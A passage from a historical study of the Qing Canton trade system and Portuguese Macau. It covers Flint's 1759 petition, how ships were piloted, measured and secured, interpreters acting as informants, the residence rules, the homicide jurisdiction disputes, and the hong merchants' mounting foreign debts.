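The monopoly irritated the English Company, which tried in 1757 and 1758 to trade again at Ningbo, a port further up the coast with lower duties and a shorter overland route for goods. Merchants at Ningbo were in favour, but in edicts of December 1757 and January 1758 the emperor closed the port to Europeans and expelled the English. At Canton, the Company's men refused to sign a promise to stay away the next season.

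They then decided to appeal to the Canton officials' superiors. They had a petition written in formal Chinese, listing their grievances and asking for other ports, and gave it to James Flint, an employee who spoke the language. He sailed north in a small vessel called the *Success*, was turned away at Ningbo, and delivered the petition on 21 July 1759 at Tianjin, about seventy miles from Beijing. The provincial governor-general reported that such an insignificant foreigner would hardly have dared to trouble the court unless there had been a real injustice. The same day, the emperor ordered the Hoppo, Li Yongbiao, removed from office and sent senior officials to investigate. Flint returned to Canton with one of them by courier horse.

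The investigators looked into corruption and searched for whoever had written the petition. They identified its translator as Liu Yabian, a minor trader from Sichuan who owed money to the Company. The authorities executed him in public on 6 December 1759. Flint spent three years in prison at Macau and could never return to China. The Hoppo lost his post for corruption, and officials confiscated the property in his mansion. Li Shiyao, the governor-general, kept his office and became acting Hoppo as well, although he had assured the court in August that foreigners would give no more trouble.

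The emperor took the complaint seriously and also punished people for the way it had reached him. The English had hoped to escape Canton's rules, but Li's five regulations of 1760 confirmed those rules and added to them. Officials also recognised a united guild of hong merchants, known as the Cohong, which could fix prices. The Europeans protested and held back their cargoes. In August the new Hoppo told them that the emperor had approved the arrangement, whose purpose was to make the merchants "jointly answerable for every trouble, great or small". The Europeans then gave in and unloaded. This is good evidence for the profit view, since the companies disliked the new rules but still preferred trading under them to sailing home.

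The same motive also led to the breakup of the Cohong. In 1771 the English Company advanced 100,000 taels to the Cohong's leader, Puankhequa, who used the money to persuade Li Shiyao to dissolve it. The historian Earl Pritchard thought the Company had paid for a disaster. Prices fell, and officials could now press their demands on each merchant separately.

### One ship from Macau to clearance

Procedure changed over the years. The most detailed descriptions of pilots, compradors and permits are in the late regulations of 1831 and 1835, which Grant reprints in full.

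A ship stopped first near Macau to hire a pilot and a comprador. By 1835 a Chinese assistant magistrate there kept a list of fourteen pilots and gave each a wooden badge to wear at his waist. For each voyage he issued a sealed licence naming the pilot and the ship's master. Guards along the river checked it before they let the ship pass. The pilot had to answer for any ship that came or went against the rules, and for foreigners who took small boats to wander among the coastal villages. Withholding a pilot was a serious threat to a large ship. In 1689 the English Company's *Defence* never went upriver, and Fordham suggests this was perhaps partly because its captain was afraid of running aground.

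The pilot took the ship through the Bocca Tigris, a narrow entrance guarded by forts and closed to foreign warships. The ship anchored at Whampoa, about fifteen kilometres below Canton, because big European ships could go no further. An officer and twelve soldiers put up a shed of matting and kept watch until the ship left. The local magistrate, who was responsible for order at the anchorage, eventually charged the trade a weekly fee for this work.

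The Hoppo or his deputy then measured the ship to determine the port charges. According to Fordham, both sides had ways of skewing the result in their favor. Customs men could measure from beyond the railings or choose a wider deck. Sailors knocked out the wedges around the masts to bring them closer together, or moved pigsties to make the deck look smaller. On the *Defence*, the argument took most of a day and ended with a payment to the measurers. In the eighteenth century, the linguist arranged the visit, announced the charge a few days later and collected it.

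After the measurement, a hong merchant promised the Hoppo in writing to act as the ship's security merchant. A ship could not trade without one. Grant explains that the role gave the merchant an imperfect monopoly of the ship's business. The captain could often sell to another hong merchant, and it became customary to pay the security merchant $700 for his expenses and risk. He guaranteed all duties on the ship's inbound and outbound cargo, and officials could fine or imprison him for what the crew did.

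Hong merchants sometimes used that fact themselves. English officers brought clocks, music boxes and mechanical toys, known in the port as "singsongs", which Canton officials wanted as presents for the court. The Hoppo made the security merchant buy them and might repay him as little as a quarter of the cost. In 1754 four merchants refused to secure six English ships for this reason. The Hoppo gave way and ordered the merchants to share the expense.

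The sailors stayed at Whampoa while the traders moved to the "factories" at Canton, buildings where merchants, or "factors", lived, worked and stored goods. They rented these from the hong merchants who owned them. The comprador faced punishment if he knew of smuggling and did not report it. Travel between Canton, Whampoa and Macau required a permit.

Only hong merchants could deal in the main goods, including tea, which MIT Visualizing Cultures calls China's most valuable export. Shopkeepers handled the smaller trade in items such as porcelain and silk cloth. The linguist hired porters as needed. Customs men watched the ship and attended the loading, and many had a personal investment in their posts. Grant quotes the historian Dilip Basu's description of the Hoppo's office, in which seven head runners each paid $700 or $800 for the job. Each had thirty assistants, and every year they drew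 lots for the posts at the ships, the warehouses and the outer customs stations. Officials could stop all this work by forbidding the foreigners to unload or trade.

Once a ship was loaded, the foreign merchants had to settle their accounts and obtain a "red chop", a clearance permit from the customs house. A captain needed the permit to leave even if he had quarrelled with the officials. Customs officials then told the forts at the river mouth to inspect the ship and let it pass.

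### Interpreters and servants as informants

Linguists had interests of their own, and officials knew it. In the seventeenth century most were bilingual men of mixed Chinese and Portuguese background who had begun as commercial brokers before governments at Macau and Canton gave them official duties. Fordham argues that this mix of private and official roles was useful to the state, which could govern foreigners through men who already knew them and already made a living from the trade, as long as their private interests did not override the state's. A linguist wanted good terms for the ship he served because he earned a commission, but he also gained from high fees and could not risk offending the Hoppo.

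In October 1689, for example, the Hoppo, Shu Shu, charged the *Defence* nearly a thousand taels more than the Company's council at Madras had allowed the chief merchant, Thomas Yale, to pay. Yale threatened to leave without trading and moved out of his lodgings. A discount of 500 taels did not bring him back. His linguist then negotiated a further discount of 200 taels with the main Chinese merchant, Gea, and came on board in tears, saying that officials would beat him to death if the English refused. Yale complained in his journal of "the insinuating devil" and agreed to pay 1,800 taels.

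The linguist was probably exaggerating, but the beatings were real. A rival captain, Francis Eldred, soon followed his own linguist's advice and tried to send a party to Canton without permission. Shu Shu put the party under house arrest. He had Eldred's linguist severely beaten and locked in a cangue, a heavy wooden collar, although a senior military commander had pleaded for him. When Yale later needed a translator for a petition and some posters denouncing the Hoppo, both linguists refused, and he found only a Chinese doctor willing to take the risk.

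Fordham explains that officials preferred to put pressure on foreigners through their linguists because beating an English merchant might have started a fight. The English depended on their linguist and often knew him well, so beating him embarrassed them and pushed them back into negotiation. The main source is a journal that Yale partly rewrote to blame the ship's captain for the failure of the voyage, so his account of who caused each quarrel is unreliable. He had less reason to invent the linguists' fear, which left him without a translator. That fear also fits the account of a French traveller of the late 1690s, who wrote that linguists who failed to report the smallest thing to the customs received fifty strokes of the bamboo.

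This method had a drawback for officials. As linguists became more frightened, English merchants looked for others to speak for them, including doctors and friendly merchants. Liu Yabian, who translated Flint's petition seventy years after the *Defence*, was the same kind of helper. By executing him, officials extended the discipline they had long applied to linguists to a man who did not hold that post.

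By the eighteenth century the reporting had become routine. Jacques Downs, a historian of the American trade whom Grant quotes, describes how a comprador gathered news from the cooks, porters, guards and money-changers around him and passed it to the linguist, who told the officials. The hong merchants also had to report what they saw, so officials had two sources on the same foreigners and could learn of a hong merchant's private dealings from his foreign customers' servants.

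Hong merchants and linguists also carried the Europeans' petitions to the Hoppo and brought back his orders. Occasionally a linguist brought a copy of the regulations to the factories as a reminder that they were still in force. Because these go-betweens controlled most of what each side heard from the other, neither side could easily do without them, which gave them some protection.

In 1835 the governor-general and his colleagues set out the chain of responsibility in full. The comprador hired the servants and answered for them, the linguist guaranteed the comprador, and a hong merchant guaranteed the linguist. Each ship now had to have two security merchants. The captain chose one to handle his business. The other served by rotation and had to report the first if he cheated on duties or ran up debts.

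### The residence rules and how strictly officials applied them

Versions of the regulations after 1760 added more about how foreigners should behave, though a rule omitted from one version could still be in force. The entries below come from the translations in Grant's appendices.

| Subject | 1760 | 1831 | 1835 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | Leave after trading, or wait at Macau | Stay until goods are sold and business is finished | Not restated |
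| Chinese staff | Linguists and compradors only | Porters, gatekeepers and water-carriers allowed | Two gatekeepers and four water-carriers per factory, and one goods-keeper per merchant |
| Women | No rule | Foreign women barred from Canton | Barred, with the hong merchant who owns the factory liable |
| Arms | No rule | Customs patrols to intercept guns | One sword, one rapier and one gun per man |
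| Petitions | No general rule | Important ones through a hong merchant | All through hong merchants, except complaints against them |
| Lending to Chinese | Forbidden | Foreigners to report unpaid debts every year | Mentioned in passing |
| Outings | No free coming and going | No wandering in villages or markets | Three days a month, ten men at most, back by five o'clock |

Under the later versions of the rules, as under Li's, most of the punishment fell on Chinese subjects. Under the 1835 rules, the hong merchants and linguists were to be punished if more than ten foreigners went out on a permitted day or if they visited a village. Foreigners themselves were usually penalized through their trade. Under the 1831 rules, a foreigner lost a month's business if he led a crowd to the city gate with an ordinary petition that the hong merchants had not refused to present.

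Officials often did not enforce these rules. The American trader William Hunter, who lived at Canton from the 1820s, recalled that foreigners disregarded the limits on visiting gardens and a nearby temple and on rowing their own boats. Foreign officers in boats with the proper flag could usually pass the customs posts without a search. The bans on learning Chinese and finding out inland prices were hard to enforce. The officials who drafted the rules of 1831 admitted that the old ones had gradually been "neglected", and their successors in 1835 wrote that some were no longer observed. These officials had a reason to say that the old rules had lapsed, since they were asking the emperor to approve new ones, but Hunter's memories agree with their account.

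In his study of Whampoa, Van Dyke goes further and finds that foreigners were not bound by local laws and could move freely around the anchorage and Canton. That seems to overstate their freedom. Officials imprisoned Flint for his petition, and in 1830, when the head of the English Company at Canton brought women to the factories, they sent the women back to Macau. Officials were selective in what they tolerated. A merchant rowing for pleasure did not endanger revenue or open a way into the interior, whereas an armed household or a direct appeal to Beijing might have done both.

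Officials had good reason to forbid foreigners from lending to the hong merchants, but equally good reason to ignore it. They had to send a fixed sum in customs duties to Beijing and cover any serious shortfall themselves. If they punished foreign lenders, the foreigners might stop trading, the duties would fall, and thousands of people in Canton might lose their work and riot. Grant thinks that an official with a short posting did best to take his share and leave the problem to his successor. The hong merchants' debts grew as a result.

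### Who gained, and who could not leave

The growth of the trade is the best evidence that Canton was profitable. Three English ships were in the Pearl River Delta in 1689. Officials wrote in 1831 that no more than thirty or forty foreign ships a year had come in the Qianlong emperor's time, while seventy or eighty, and sometimes a hundred, came in their own. The officials used these round numbers to argue that the old rule on wintering was out of date, but the figures fit the long growth that historians describe. Europeans are unlikely to have sent more and more ships to a port where they lost money. The court also gained, since the Hoppo sent as much as 855,000 taels of duties a year to the emperor's private purse.

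Some foreigners preferred Canton to home. At the end of 1831, the American trader Robert Bennet Forbes wrote that he would not exchange it for London, with its duties, entries, permits and endless forms. Officials had asked the emperor for eight regulations on foreign merchants ten months earlier, so his remark suggests that the regulations did not much hinder his business.

Profit is a weaker explanation of why the Chinese merchants stayed in place. Tirthankar Roy, reviewing a book by Van Dyke, notes that the rules came to favour the European companies, while Chinese merchants worked within stricter limits. Around 1730, the hong merchant Tan Hunqua wrote to the English and Dutch companies in Europe to complain of overpricing and kickbacks in contracts that their agents had made with his rivals. In 1731, at the foreigners' own request, the Hoppo imposed an early limit by forbidding hong merchants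 to write to Europe at all. Roy quotes Van Dyke as saying that, for the officials, "All that mattered was that harmony was maintained in Canton".

The system of liability also needed guarantors with money and a reputation to lose, as the emperor had said in 1745. Officials could punish a poor guarantor as easily as a rich one, but he could not pay another merchant's duties. Yet officials had reasons to license men who did not meet this standard. Of the thirty-six hong merchants licensed between 1760 and 1843, twenty-nine got their licences from six of the thirty Hoppos. Many of those six had arrived at Canton in debt to the imperial household and needed the fees. The historian Kuo-tung Ch'en found that nineteenth-century recruits included former linguists, compradors, opium dealers and a household servant.

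Foreign merchants could sail away if they were losing money, but a hong merchant could hardly ever retire, even if he was trading at a loss. In 1807 Puankhequa II, the son of the man who had led the Cohong, is said to have paid $500,000 for permission to stop trading, and officials later revoked it.

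## Macau and the view that confinement was a bargain

Unlike the English at Canton, the Portuguese at Macau could not simply sail away when trade went badly, because they had houses and churches in the town and many had married and raised children there. Chinese officials could have starved them out, but in almost three centuries they never drove them from the town. The Portuguese who ran Macau did not claim to own it. A third view of confinement holds that Macau lasted because neither side pressed its claim fully. Villiers (1980), in *Silk & Silver*, finds no written agreement behind the settlement and thinks it survived because it suited both parties. The Portuguese got a secure place in a very profitable trading network. The Chinese got most of the benefit of foreign trade while keeping foreigners out of the country and stopping their own people from leaving.

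### How officials came to tolerate the town

Historians disagree about who let the Portuguese into Macau. Fujitani (2022), in *The Viceroy and the Portuguese*, sets out the main answers. Fujita Toyohachi thought officials in Guangdong let them in, quietly defying the court. Dai Yixuan thought the Portuguese got in through bribery and intimidation, and Tan Shibao has argued that the court itself authorised the town. Most historians now say that several levels of government tacitly approved because each gained something. Fujitani agrees that many officials were involved, but finds that they were competing with one another.

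On paper, the governor-general of Guangdong and Guangxi controlled foreign trade and used its taxes to pay his armies. But foreigners traded on islands more than 120 kilometres from Canton, and he lived about 250 kilometres inland from the city. The most senior official who visited the islands was the *haidao*, a middle-ranking superintendent of the coast. Between 1553 and 1557, one of them, Wang Bo, reached an agreement with a Portuguese captain, Leonel de Sousa, that allowed Portuguese ships to dock at Macau and pay a basic duty of 20 per cent. The navy sometimes hired Portuguese ships to fight pirates, and the emperor wanted exotic medicines for his rituals, so the Portuguese had more than one possible patron.

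Wu Guifang became governor-general in October 1563, when the province was fighting pirates on the coast and the Yao people inland and needed money for both wars. He sent a censor, Pang Shangpeng, to investigate Macau. Pang called it a haven for criminals and wanted the *haidao* stationed beside the port to make the Portuguese take down their houses and leave with their ships. Wu also discovered that a Portuguese ambassador, Gil de Góis, was waiting at Macau to offer tribute to the emperor, and that the *haidao* had not told him.

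In 1564 a Ming naval squadron from Zhelin, unpaid for five months, mutinied. The mutineers defeated the fleet defending Canton and plundered the surrounding countryside. Yu Dayou, the general Wu chose to deal with them, recruited Portuguese ships. In return he promised to recommend their embassy to the emperor, although he knew Wu didn't want him to. The combined fleet routed the mutineers in November. Wu praised Yu to the court, then ordered him to draw up a plan for destroying Macau. Fujitani thinks the order was mostly meant to humble a successful general. Yu denounced the Portuguese and declared himself ready to attack, but no attack took place.

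Early in 1565, Wu reported the embassy and the town to the court, and advised rejecting the embassy as illegitimate. The Ministry of Rites agreed in May. Wu also created a permanent military post to "hold down" the ships at Macau, and told its holder to work alongside the *haidao* so that neither could run the coast alone. The governor-general thus kept the trade and its taxes, and the Portuguese kept their houses but did not become recognised vassals of the emperor. Fujitani suggests that later governors-general preferred this arrangement because merchants who depended on them were more useful than vassals who answered to Beijing.

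The argument over what to do with the town continued for decades. According to the official history of the Ming, some officials in the 1610s still wanted to destroy it, and others wanted to move the Portuguese to Langbai, an outer anchorage where they could trade from their ships. Zhang Minggang, then governor-general, successfully argued for leaving them in Macau. He said they relied on China for their daily food there, so officials could deal with them at once if they plotted anything, whereas nobody could police them on the open sea.

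China let Westerners live and trade at one point on the coast for the revenue, while watching them closely and keeping them too dependent to be dangerous. The historian K. C. Fok named this policy in his thesis, *The Macao formula* (1978). He traces it as a Chinese way of managing Westerners up to the Opium War, so the Canton system would be a later use of the same idea.

### Rent, food and walls

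The annual ground rent may have begun as a bribe. Wong's *Análise Histórica do Período do Estabelecimento de Macau* (2002) describes how money the Portuguese had been paying privately became rent for the imperial treasury. Guangdong's tax registers then recorded their right to use the land as tenants. Fujitani is more suspicious of bribery stories, pointing out that the tale of a corrupt *haidao* selling Chinese land became popular only after 1573, when the office had lost much of its power and governors-general had reason to blame it. The Academy of Chinese Studies puts the rent at 500 taels of silver a year, with another 15 taels for the officials to guard against corruption. The rent was trivial compared with Canton's customs revenue, and its main value to China was probably that each payment acknowledged China as the landlord.

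Chinese officials had a much stronger hold over Macau through its food supply. In 1574 they built the Border Gate across the narrow neck of land that joins Macau to the mainland, and in 1621 they added a fort behind it at Qianshan. According to Villiers, the Chinese passed supplies through the gate and at other times sealed it with strips of paper, letting through only customs officers and a few authorised Portuguese. The town also bought its silk at Canton, and its council wrote that "not losing this city" depended on that trade (quoted in Flores 2002, *The Portuguese Chromosome*).

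In 1635, an English ship gave Chinese officials a reason to use this hold over Macau. The Portuguese viceroy at Goa had hired the *London* to fetch copper and guns from the town, hoping that the Dutch would let an English ship through their blockade. He forbade the English to deal with the Chinese, but Puga (2013), in *The British Presence in Macau, 1635–1793*, recounts that they asked Chinese officials for a port of their own and offered to sell far below Portuguese prices. Officials fined Macau for the ship's visit. To make the town pay, they cut off its food and ordered its Chinese residents to leave. The Portuguese paid a large sum at the next Canton fair. Puga finds that officials used the same method for centuries. English traders concluded that if they ever seized Macau, officials could shut the gate and starve them too, though a British force still landed there in 1808.

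The ban on walls was less successful. Flores explains that Chinese officials saw a walled Macau as practically self-governing, and for more than fifty years the town had no walls. The Portuguese built them after the Dutch threat became serious, and the walls stayed up. They later became a boundary that also suited China. Foreigners could not live beyond them, and until 1848 seven Chinese villages between the wall and the Border Gate kept paying taxes to Xiangshan county, to which Macau belonged.

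Local Chinese supervision varied a good deal. The Ming had kept three minor officials in the town. The early Qing, busy with wars elsewhere, abolished their posts and left Macau to a county magistrate some sixty kilometres away. In 1730 officials in Guangdong proposed an assistant magistrate at Qianshan. In 1743 the governor-general Ce Leng, who would soon recommend the security merchants at Canton, asked for someone more senior as well. He obtained a sub-prefect with troops, based at Qianshan, and officials decided to move the assistant magistrate into Macau. The Portuguese threatened to abandon the town. Liu (2005), in *A Justiça Qing e os Crimes de Morte em Macau*, records that the assistant magistrate then opened a "temporary" office in Mong-Há, a village outside the wall. His office moved inside the wall in 1800.

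Two sets of written rules completed these arrangements. The *haidao* Yu Anxing drafted the first, from 1614. According to Saldanha's *Autoridade Imperial e Simbolística da sua Contradição* (2002), its five articles barred Japanese from the town, forbade the Portuguese to buy Chinese people, and dealt with smuggling, new building and the taxation of ships. The sub-prefect Zhang Rulin drew up the second, of twelve articles, in 1749. Officials had both sets carved in stone and placed in the Portuguese town hall.

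### A council with two masters

In 1582 the governor-general summoned Macau's leading men, who brought him velvets, crystals and mirrors worth 4,000 cruzados. He told them that foreigners could stay if they obeyed the laws of the empire. That year, the residents also swore allegiance to Philip II, who had just become king of Portugal as well as Spain, and decided to ask for a town council. Goa issued its charter four years later.

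The council had three elected aldermen, two lay judges and a procurator, according to the International Society for Chinese Law and History. The procurator dealt with Chinese officials, with help from an office of interpreters that the council regulated in 1627. The town chose thirty of its leading men to bargain on everyone's behalf at the Canton fairs. The council also borrowed Chinese methods of control. It put a headman in charge of each street, kept lists of Chinese residents, and in 1691 ordered anyone not on the list to leave within three days.

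When Chinese officials came to the town hall, the councillors bowed to the ground. The viceroy at Goa complained in 1720 that they did so seven times, and said Christians should kneel that way only to God. In 1783 Portugal's colonial minister, Martinho de Mello e Castro, called the councillors ignorant men who cared only for trade and tried to soften Chinese tyranny with "servile humiliations". Both men wanted more power over the council, but they described its policy fairly enough, since it gave way on ceremony, fines and most points of principle and kept the trade.

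The council could be evasive even when it yielded. In 1749 it paid forty patacas, or silver dollars, towards carving and translating Zhang Rulin's code. The Portuguese version put up in the town hall omitted the twelfth article, which banned the spreading of Christianity. It also changed the fifth article. In the Chinese text, Portuguese who killed Chinese went before a Chinese court, but the Portuguese text shortened this to a vague promise to proceed as before and inform the king of Portugal. Liu observes that the difference had little practical effect, because Chinese officials tried the cases and followed their own version. With the Portuguese text, however, the council could obey China without admitting to Goa and Lisbon how much it had accepted.

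### The killing of Chen Huiqian

Killings strained the arrangement most, because both governments claimed authority over the killer. Liu finds seventeen homicide cases involving foreigners at Macau between the start of the Qing dynasty and 1849, fifteen of them with Chinese victims. Qing law treated foreigners living in China as subjects. If a man killed another in a brawl, the county magistrate tried him, the magistrate's superiors reviewed the case, and the penalty was strangulation. In Macau's cases, officials were supposed to carry out the sentence at Canton. But a viceroy at Goa in 1689 and the king of Portugal in 1712 forbade Macau's Portuguese to obey Chinese officials.

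The county magistrate had three months from the day of an ordinary homicide to deal with the case, and faced punishment if he ran over. He could not begin the trial if the Portuguese would not hand over the suspect. Officials therefore often concealed such cases or reported a brawl as an accident, although they risked at least a beating if anyone found out.

In 1710 a Portuguese captain, Manuel Álvares de Oliveira, killed a Chinese man and threw the body into the sea in a sack that bore the captain's own mark. The magistrate took 120 taels to intercede for the captain. The authorities still put him to death, but at Macau rather than Canton, with a Chinese executioner. Chinese records do not mention the case, perhaps because officials could not report an execution that should have taken place at Canton.

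In 1743 Chen Huiqian, a Chinese merchant at Macau, was going home drunk when he met a Portuguese man named Anselmo. They quarrelled and fought, and Anselmo fatally stabbed him. The Xiangshan magistrate sent an expert to examine the body, questioned Anselmo and passed the case up to Ce Leng, who had arrived in Guangdong only that year. Ce Leng decided to settle it quickly and make some allowance for local custom. The magistrate tried Anselmo in Xiangshan and condemned him to death. Guards took him back to Macau, where the Portuguese held him in their own prison. He was hanged early in 1744 in front of Chen's relatives, the magistrate and an official from Canton.

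Ce Leng then told the emperor that it was hard to get suspects out of Macau, which his predecessors had avoided reporting. He asked for a special procedure, and the emperor approved one. From 1744 the Xiangshan magistrate would try any foreigner at Macau accused of a capital crime, and the governor-general would review the verdict. The Portuguese would guard the prisoner, and both sides would take part in the execution at Macau. Beijing would receive a report afterwards. China gave up holding suspects in its own prison, taking them to Canton and getting the emperor's approval before an execution, but it kept control of the trial and the sentence.

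The Portuguese did not become much more cooperative. One man who had killed a Chinese resident offered the family 4,000 taels to keep quiet, eight times the annual rent for the whole town, but someone informed on him. After a foreigner stabbed a shop worker, Tang Yazhen, in November 1792, the Portuguese authorities suggested that Tang had bent down and fallen on a knife. The magistrate answered with the autopsy and the testimony of neighbours. The Portuguese then asked for a list of people Tang disliked. When the magistrate sent men to speed up the case, Portuguese officials hid from them and no interpreter appeared. After fifteen days without an arrest, the governor-general intervened. By 8 January 1793 the magistrate was writing to the procurator about handing over a suspect, Manuel Dias.

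### Why the council turned away more trade

The council could also refuse the emperor. In 1719 and again in 1733, the court proposed to centre all foreign trade on Macau, which would have brought the town a great deal of business and kept other Europeans away from Canton. A chapter of Puga's book, *Macau as a centre for Chinese control of the European "barbarians"* (2013), explains that the council declined both times. It said that foreigners corrupted the town's morals, and it feared that if they settled permanently, Macau's own merchants would lose their freedom to act and their privileges. It preferred to collect import duties and have British traders pay to use the names of Portuguese firms, which they needed because Portuguese law barred foreigners from owning land or opening businesses in the town.

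The Portuguese kept their settlement despite these refusals, which is hard to explain if they stayed only on terms China dictated. The refusals did not keep other Europeans away for long, however. The staff of the European companies spent the months between Canton's trading seasons, roughly March to September, in Macau. The council wanted to collect rent from them without facing their competition, but it never found a way to do both. By the end of the eighteenth century the town's economy depended on the companies' staff, while Portuguese officials and clergy blamed the British for high prices, prostitution and a taste for luxury.

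This was a good outcome for China. Canton's residence rules worked only because the foreigners had somewhere nearby to go, and officials left the Portuguese to govern most of them there. Macau became the place where merchants in the Canton trade waited, with a Portuguese council to manage it and a Chinese gate at one end.

### A colony in all but name?

One objection to the bargain view, that Macau was an ordinary colony, projects the town's later status onto its earlier history. Macau did have a Portuguese council and courts, cannon, walls, and from 1623 a governor sent from Goa. In 1622 its people had beaten off a Dutch attack. Villiers accepts that the Portuguese lived outside Chinese law in practice from the start. But the Crown's own instructions for its judge at Macau gave him no authority over Chinese residents, and Anselmo's trial shows that the exemption Villiers describes did not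 cover the killing of a Chinese person. According to the Macau Daily Times obituary of Fok, he coined his phrase to distinguish Macau from other places that people call colonies. The governor's powers over the council grew from the 1780s, and Governor Amaral broke the old arrangement in the 1840s, but China did not fully concede Portuguese sovereignty until 1887.

The objection that Macau was simply another case of state power is harder to answer. China could cut off the town's food, and the town paid when officials pressed hard enough. But officials also depended on Macau. Wu Guifang needed the taxes, Yu Dayou needed the ships, and a magistrate with an unsolved killing needed the council's help to save his career. The Portuguese threat to leave kept a Chinese office outside the wall for more than half a century. The bargain was unequal, and Fujitani is right that it did not benefit every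 Chinese official, but both sides could do each other harm and usually held back.

The Chinese and the Portuguese also never had to agree on what the arrangement was. Liu, Flores and Saldanha together show that the Chinese, Macau's council and the council's own superiors each understood it differently.

| Question | Chinese officials | Macau's council | Goa and Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose land was it? | The emperor's, let to foreigners for rent | "The land belongs to the king of China" | The Crown's by "incontestable right", according to Lisbon in 1783 |
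| Who judged a Portuguese who killed a Chinese? | The Xiangshan magistrate, under Qing law | Chinese officials, after as much delay as possible | Orders of 1689 and 1712 forbade obedience to Chinese officials |
| What was the code of 1749? | Rules that foreigners had to obey | A "treaty of stone" | An insult to the Crown and to Christianity |

The council's position depended on keeping the first and third columns separate, which was easier because Goa was months away by sea and few people in Lisbon could read Chinese. One of the flattering stories the Portuguese told themselves was that the emperor had given them Macau as a reward for defeating pirates. Flores thinks the residents made this up in the 1620s, when they wanted to impress their king, and probably based it on the mutiny of 1564, which took place after they had settled there. The emperor's officials also went on collecting rent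 for the land, which suggests he had not given it away.

The inscribed stones came to be used as evidence that the emperor had given Macau to the Portuguese. In 1776 a priest wanted to see them, but a friend dissuaded him because the councillors disliked such curiosity. Sir George Staunton, secretary to Britain's first embassy to China, visited the town hall in January 1794 and later wrote that its columns recorded the emperor's solemn cession of Macau. Staunton could not read Chinese, but his young son, who had learned it during the embassy and was with him, noted in his diary that the inscriptions acknowledged the emperor's authority.

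## The view that confinement was hollowed out from inside

Historians who think the Canton system decayed from within point to the hong merchants' debts, to opium, and to private traders whom no company controlled. By 1794, the hong merchants had spent fourteen years paying off one another's debts. Van Dyke argues more generally that the trade was stable and predictable for most of its life, and that its success helped to ruin it. According to the publisher's summary of his book *The Canton Trade* (IndiePubs, 2006), rising revenue kept officials from noticing the slow decay of the lower ranks of their administration, and war toppled the system mainly because "it had already defeated itself".

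Corruption alone does not show that the system decayed from within, because Canton had some even in the 1720s, when Van Dyke finds the trade stable. For this view to be right, something must have grown bad enough over the next century to stop the system from working. The merchants' finances are the best place to look for evidence of this, because their creditors kept careful records.

### How the merchants came to owe each other's debts

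From the 1760s many hong merchants borrowed from private foreigners, although Li Shiyao's regulations forbade it. Much of the money came from British fortunes made in India. The owners of these fortunes usually sent their money home by buying bills from the English Company at Canton, payable in London. In 1773–74 the Company could not offer any bills, so the owners lent to Chinese merchants instead, often at 16 to 20 per cent a year and sometimes at 40. One borrower defaulted in 1775, the creditors stopped lending, and the other borrowers could not refinance. By 1779 private British creditors were claiming $4,347,300, most of it interest.

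Creditors at Madras promised the British naval commander in India a tenth of whatever debts he recovered, and he sent a frigate to Canton. Officials there applied a Chinese rule that interest could not exceed the original loan, and eventually recognised 600,000 taels, about a fifth of what the British claimed. Two merchants, Yngshaw and Kewshaw, owed all of that sum. They were bankrupt and faced exile in the far northwest, so others had to pay it.

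Only four of the surviving houses did much business. Grant describes how the Hoppo ordered these merchants to his office every day, kept them waiting from morning to night and never saw them. His deputy threatened to put chains around their necks. They offered to surrender their licences, but finally signed. From 1780 the hong merchants as a body had to pay the foreign debts of any member who failed, without limit. In exchange, officials allowed a levy on the trade to cover the cost. The money, which foreigners called the Consoo Fund, went into a chest at the merchants' guild hall.

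The fund worked poorly as insurance. Nobody independent managed it, adjusted the levy to the risk or built up a reserve against a large failure. Officials also drew on it for flood relief, military campaigns and clocks for the court. Careful merchants had to help pay for reckless ones, and foreign lenders had less reason to distinguish between the two. The private trader W. S. Davidson told a House of Lords committee in 1830 that he "often selected bankrupts to deal with". They gave better prices than solvent merchants, and he trusted their share of the English Company's business would let them pay him.

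The totals below are Grant's, based on figures by Kuo-tung Ch'en, and the averages divide each total by the number of years.

| Years | Houses whose foreign debts the guild took on | Total in taels | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–99 | 5 | 1,621,000 | 81,000 |
| 1800–14 | 3 | 1,706,000 | 114,000 |
| 1815–28 | 4 | 1,725,000 | 123,000 |
| 1829–42 | 3 | 2,794,000 | 200,000 |

The yearly burden rose about two and a half times, but the number of foreign ships had at least doubled by 1831, so the burden per ship may not have grown much. But fewer merchants could bear the burden. In 1829 the guild had seven members, and foreigners believed only three were solvent.

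### Why sound merchants stayed away

The sale of licences made this worse. A handful of Hoppos, many of them in debt, had granted most of the licences, some of which reportedly cost as much as $200,000. In 1826 Howqua II, the richest of the hong merchants, paid $500,000 just to transfer his licence to his son, who died seven years later.

The English Company recorded in 1829 that a rich merchant's son would rather be a dog than head a hong. One hong merchant said he would give the government eight-tenths of his property if he could go home with the rest. The Company was then keeping its ships out of port to force reforms, so it had reason to collect such remarks. But it also heard that nobody came forward even after the Hoppo cut his fee from 70,000 taels to 10,000.

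Officials then relaxed the terms. From 1830 a newcomer could trade on trial for a year or two, and afterwards needed only two existing merchants to guarantee him. Six joined that year. William Jardine, a leading British private trader, described some of them as "broken down opium brokers". Two of the six did not last until the new year. Chingqua could not pay 2,500 taels in charges on a single ship. The Tuckune house gave the Hoppo three pairs of gold watches but still owed $990 for them, and it lost its licence when the seller asked the Hoppo to make it pay.

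### The failure of Hingtae

The most important of the new houses was Hingtae, run by two young brothers named Yan. Their father, a money-changer, had left them $50,000 to $60,000, and their licence reportedly cost $58,367. Soon after they opened, English women came up to the factories against the rules, and officials imprisoned the managing brother, Yan Qixiang, for more than a month. He put the loss at $100,000 and said he lost as much again in 1834, when officials were quarrelling with Lord Napier, Britain's new superintendent of trade. Yan gave these figures in a letter to Jardine, his largest creditor, after the business had failed, so he had good reason to blame the officials. The figures still show what a guarantor could lose through the conduct of foreigners he could not control.

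At its height Hingtae handled a fifth or a quarter of Canton's legal foreign trade, with almost no capital. It bought imports on long credit and quickly resold them for cash. It was said to be losing $500,000 a year on cotton supplied by Jardine, Matheson & Co. Hingtae stopped payment at the end of 1836. Three hong merchants and three foreigners then examined the claims together, and for the first time foreign creditors could inspect the Chinese account books.

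| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Claims submitted by foreign creditors | $2,738,768 |
| Claims the committee allowed | $2,470,332 |
| Debt charged to the other hong merchants, December 1837 | 1,656,000 taels, or about $2.3 million |
| Yearly instalment for eight years, without interest | 207,000 taels, or about $287,500 |

If ten houses had shared the instalment equally, each would have owed about $28,750 a year. Jardine wrote in February 1837 that no house except Howqua's and Puankhequa's had $20,000. The merchants had asked for twenty years to pay. In 1838 they also had to take on the old debts of Kinqua, another failing house, at 72,000 taels a year for ten years, plus interest. The levy could not cover both payments.

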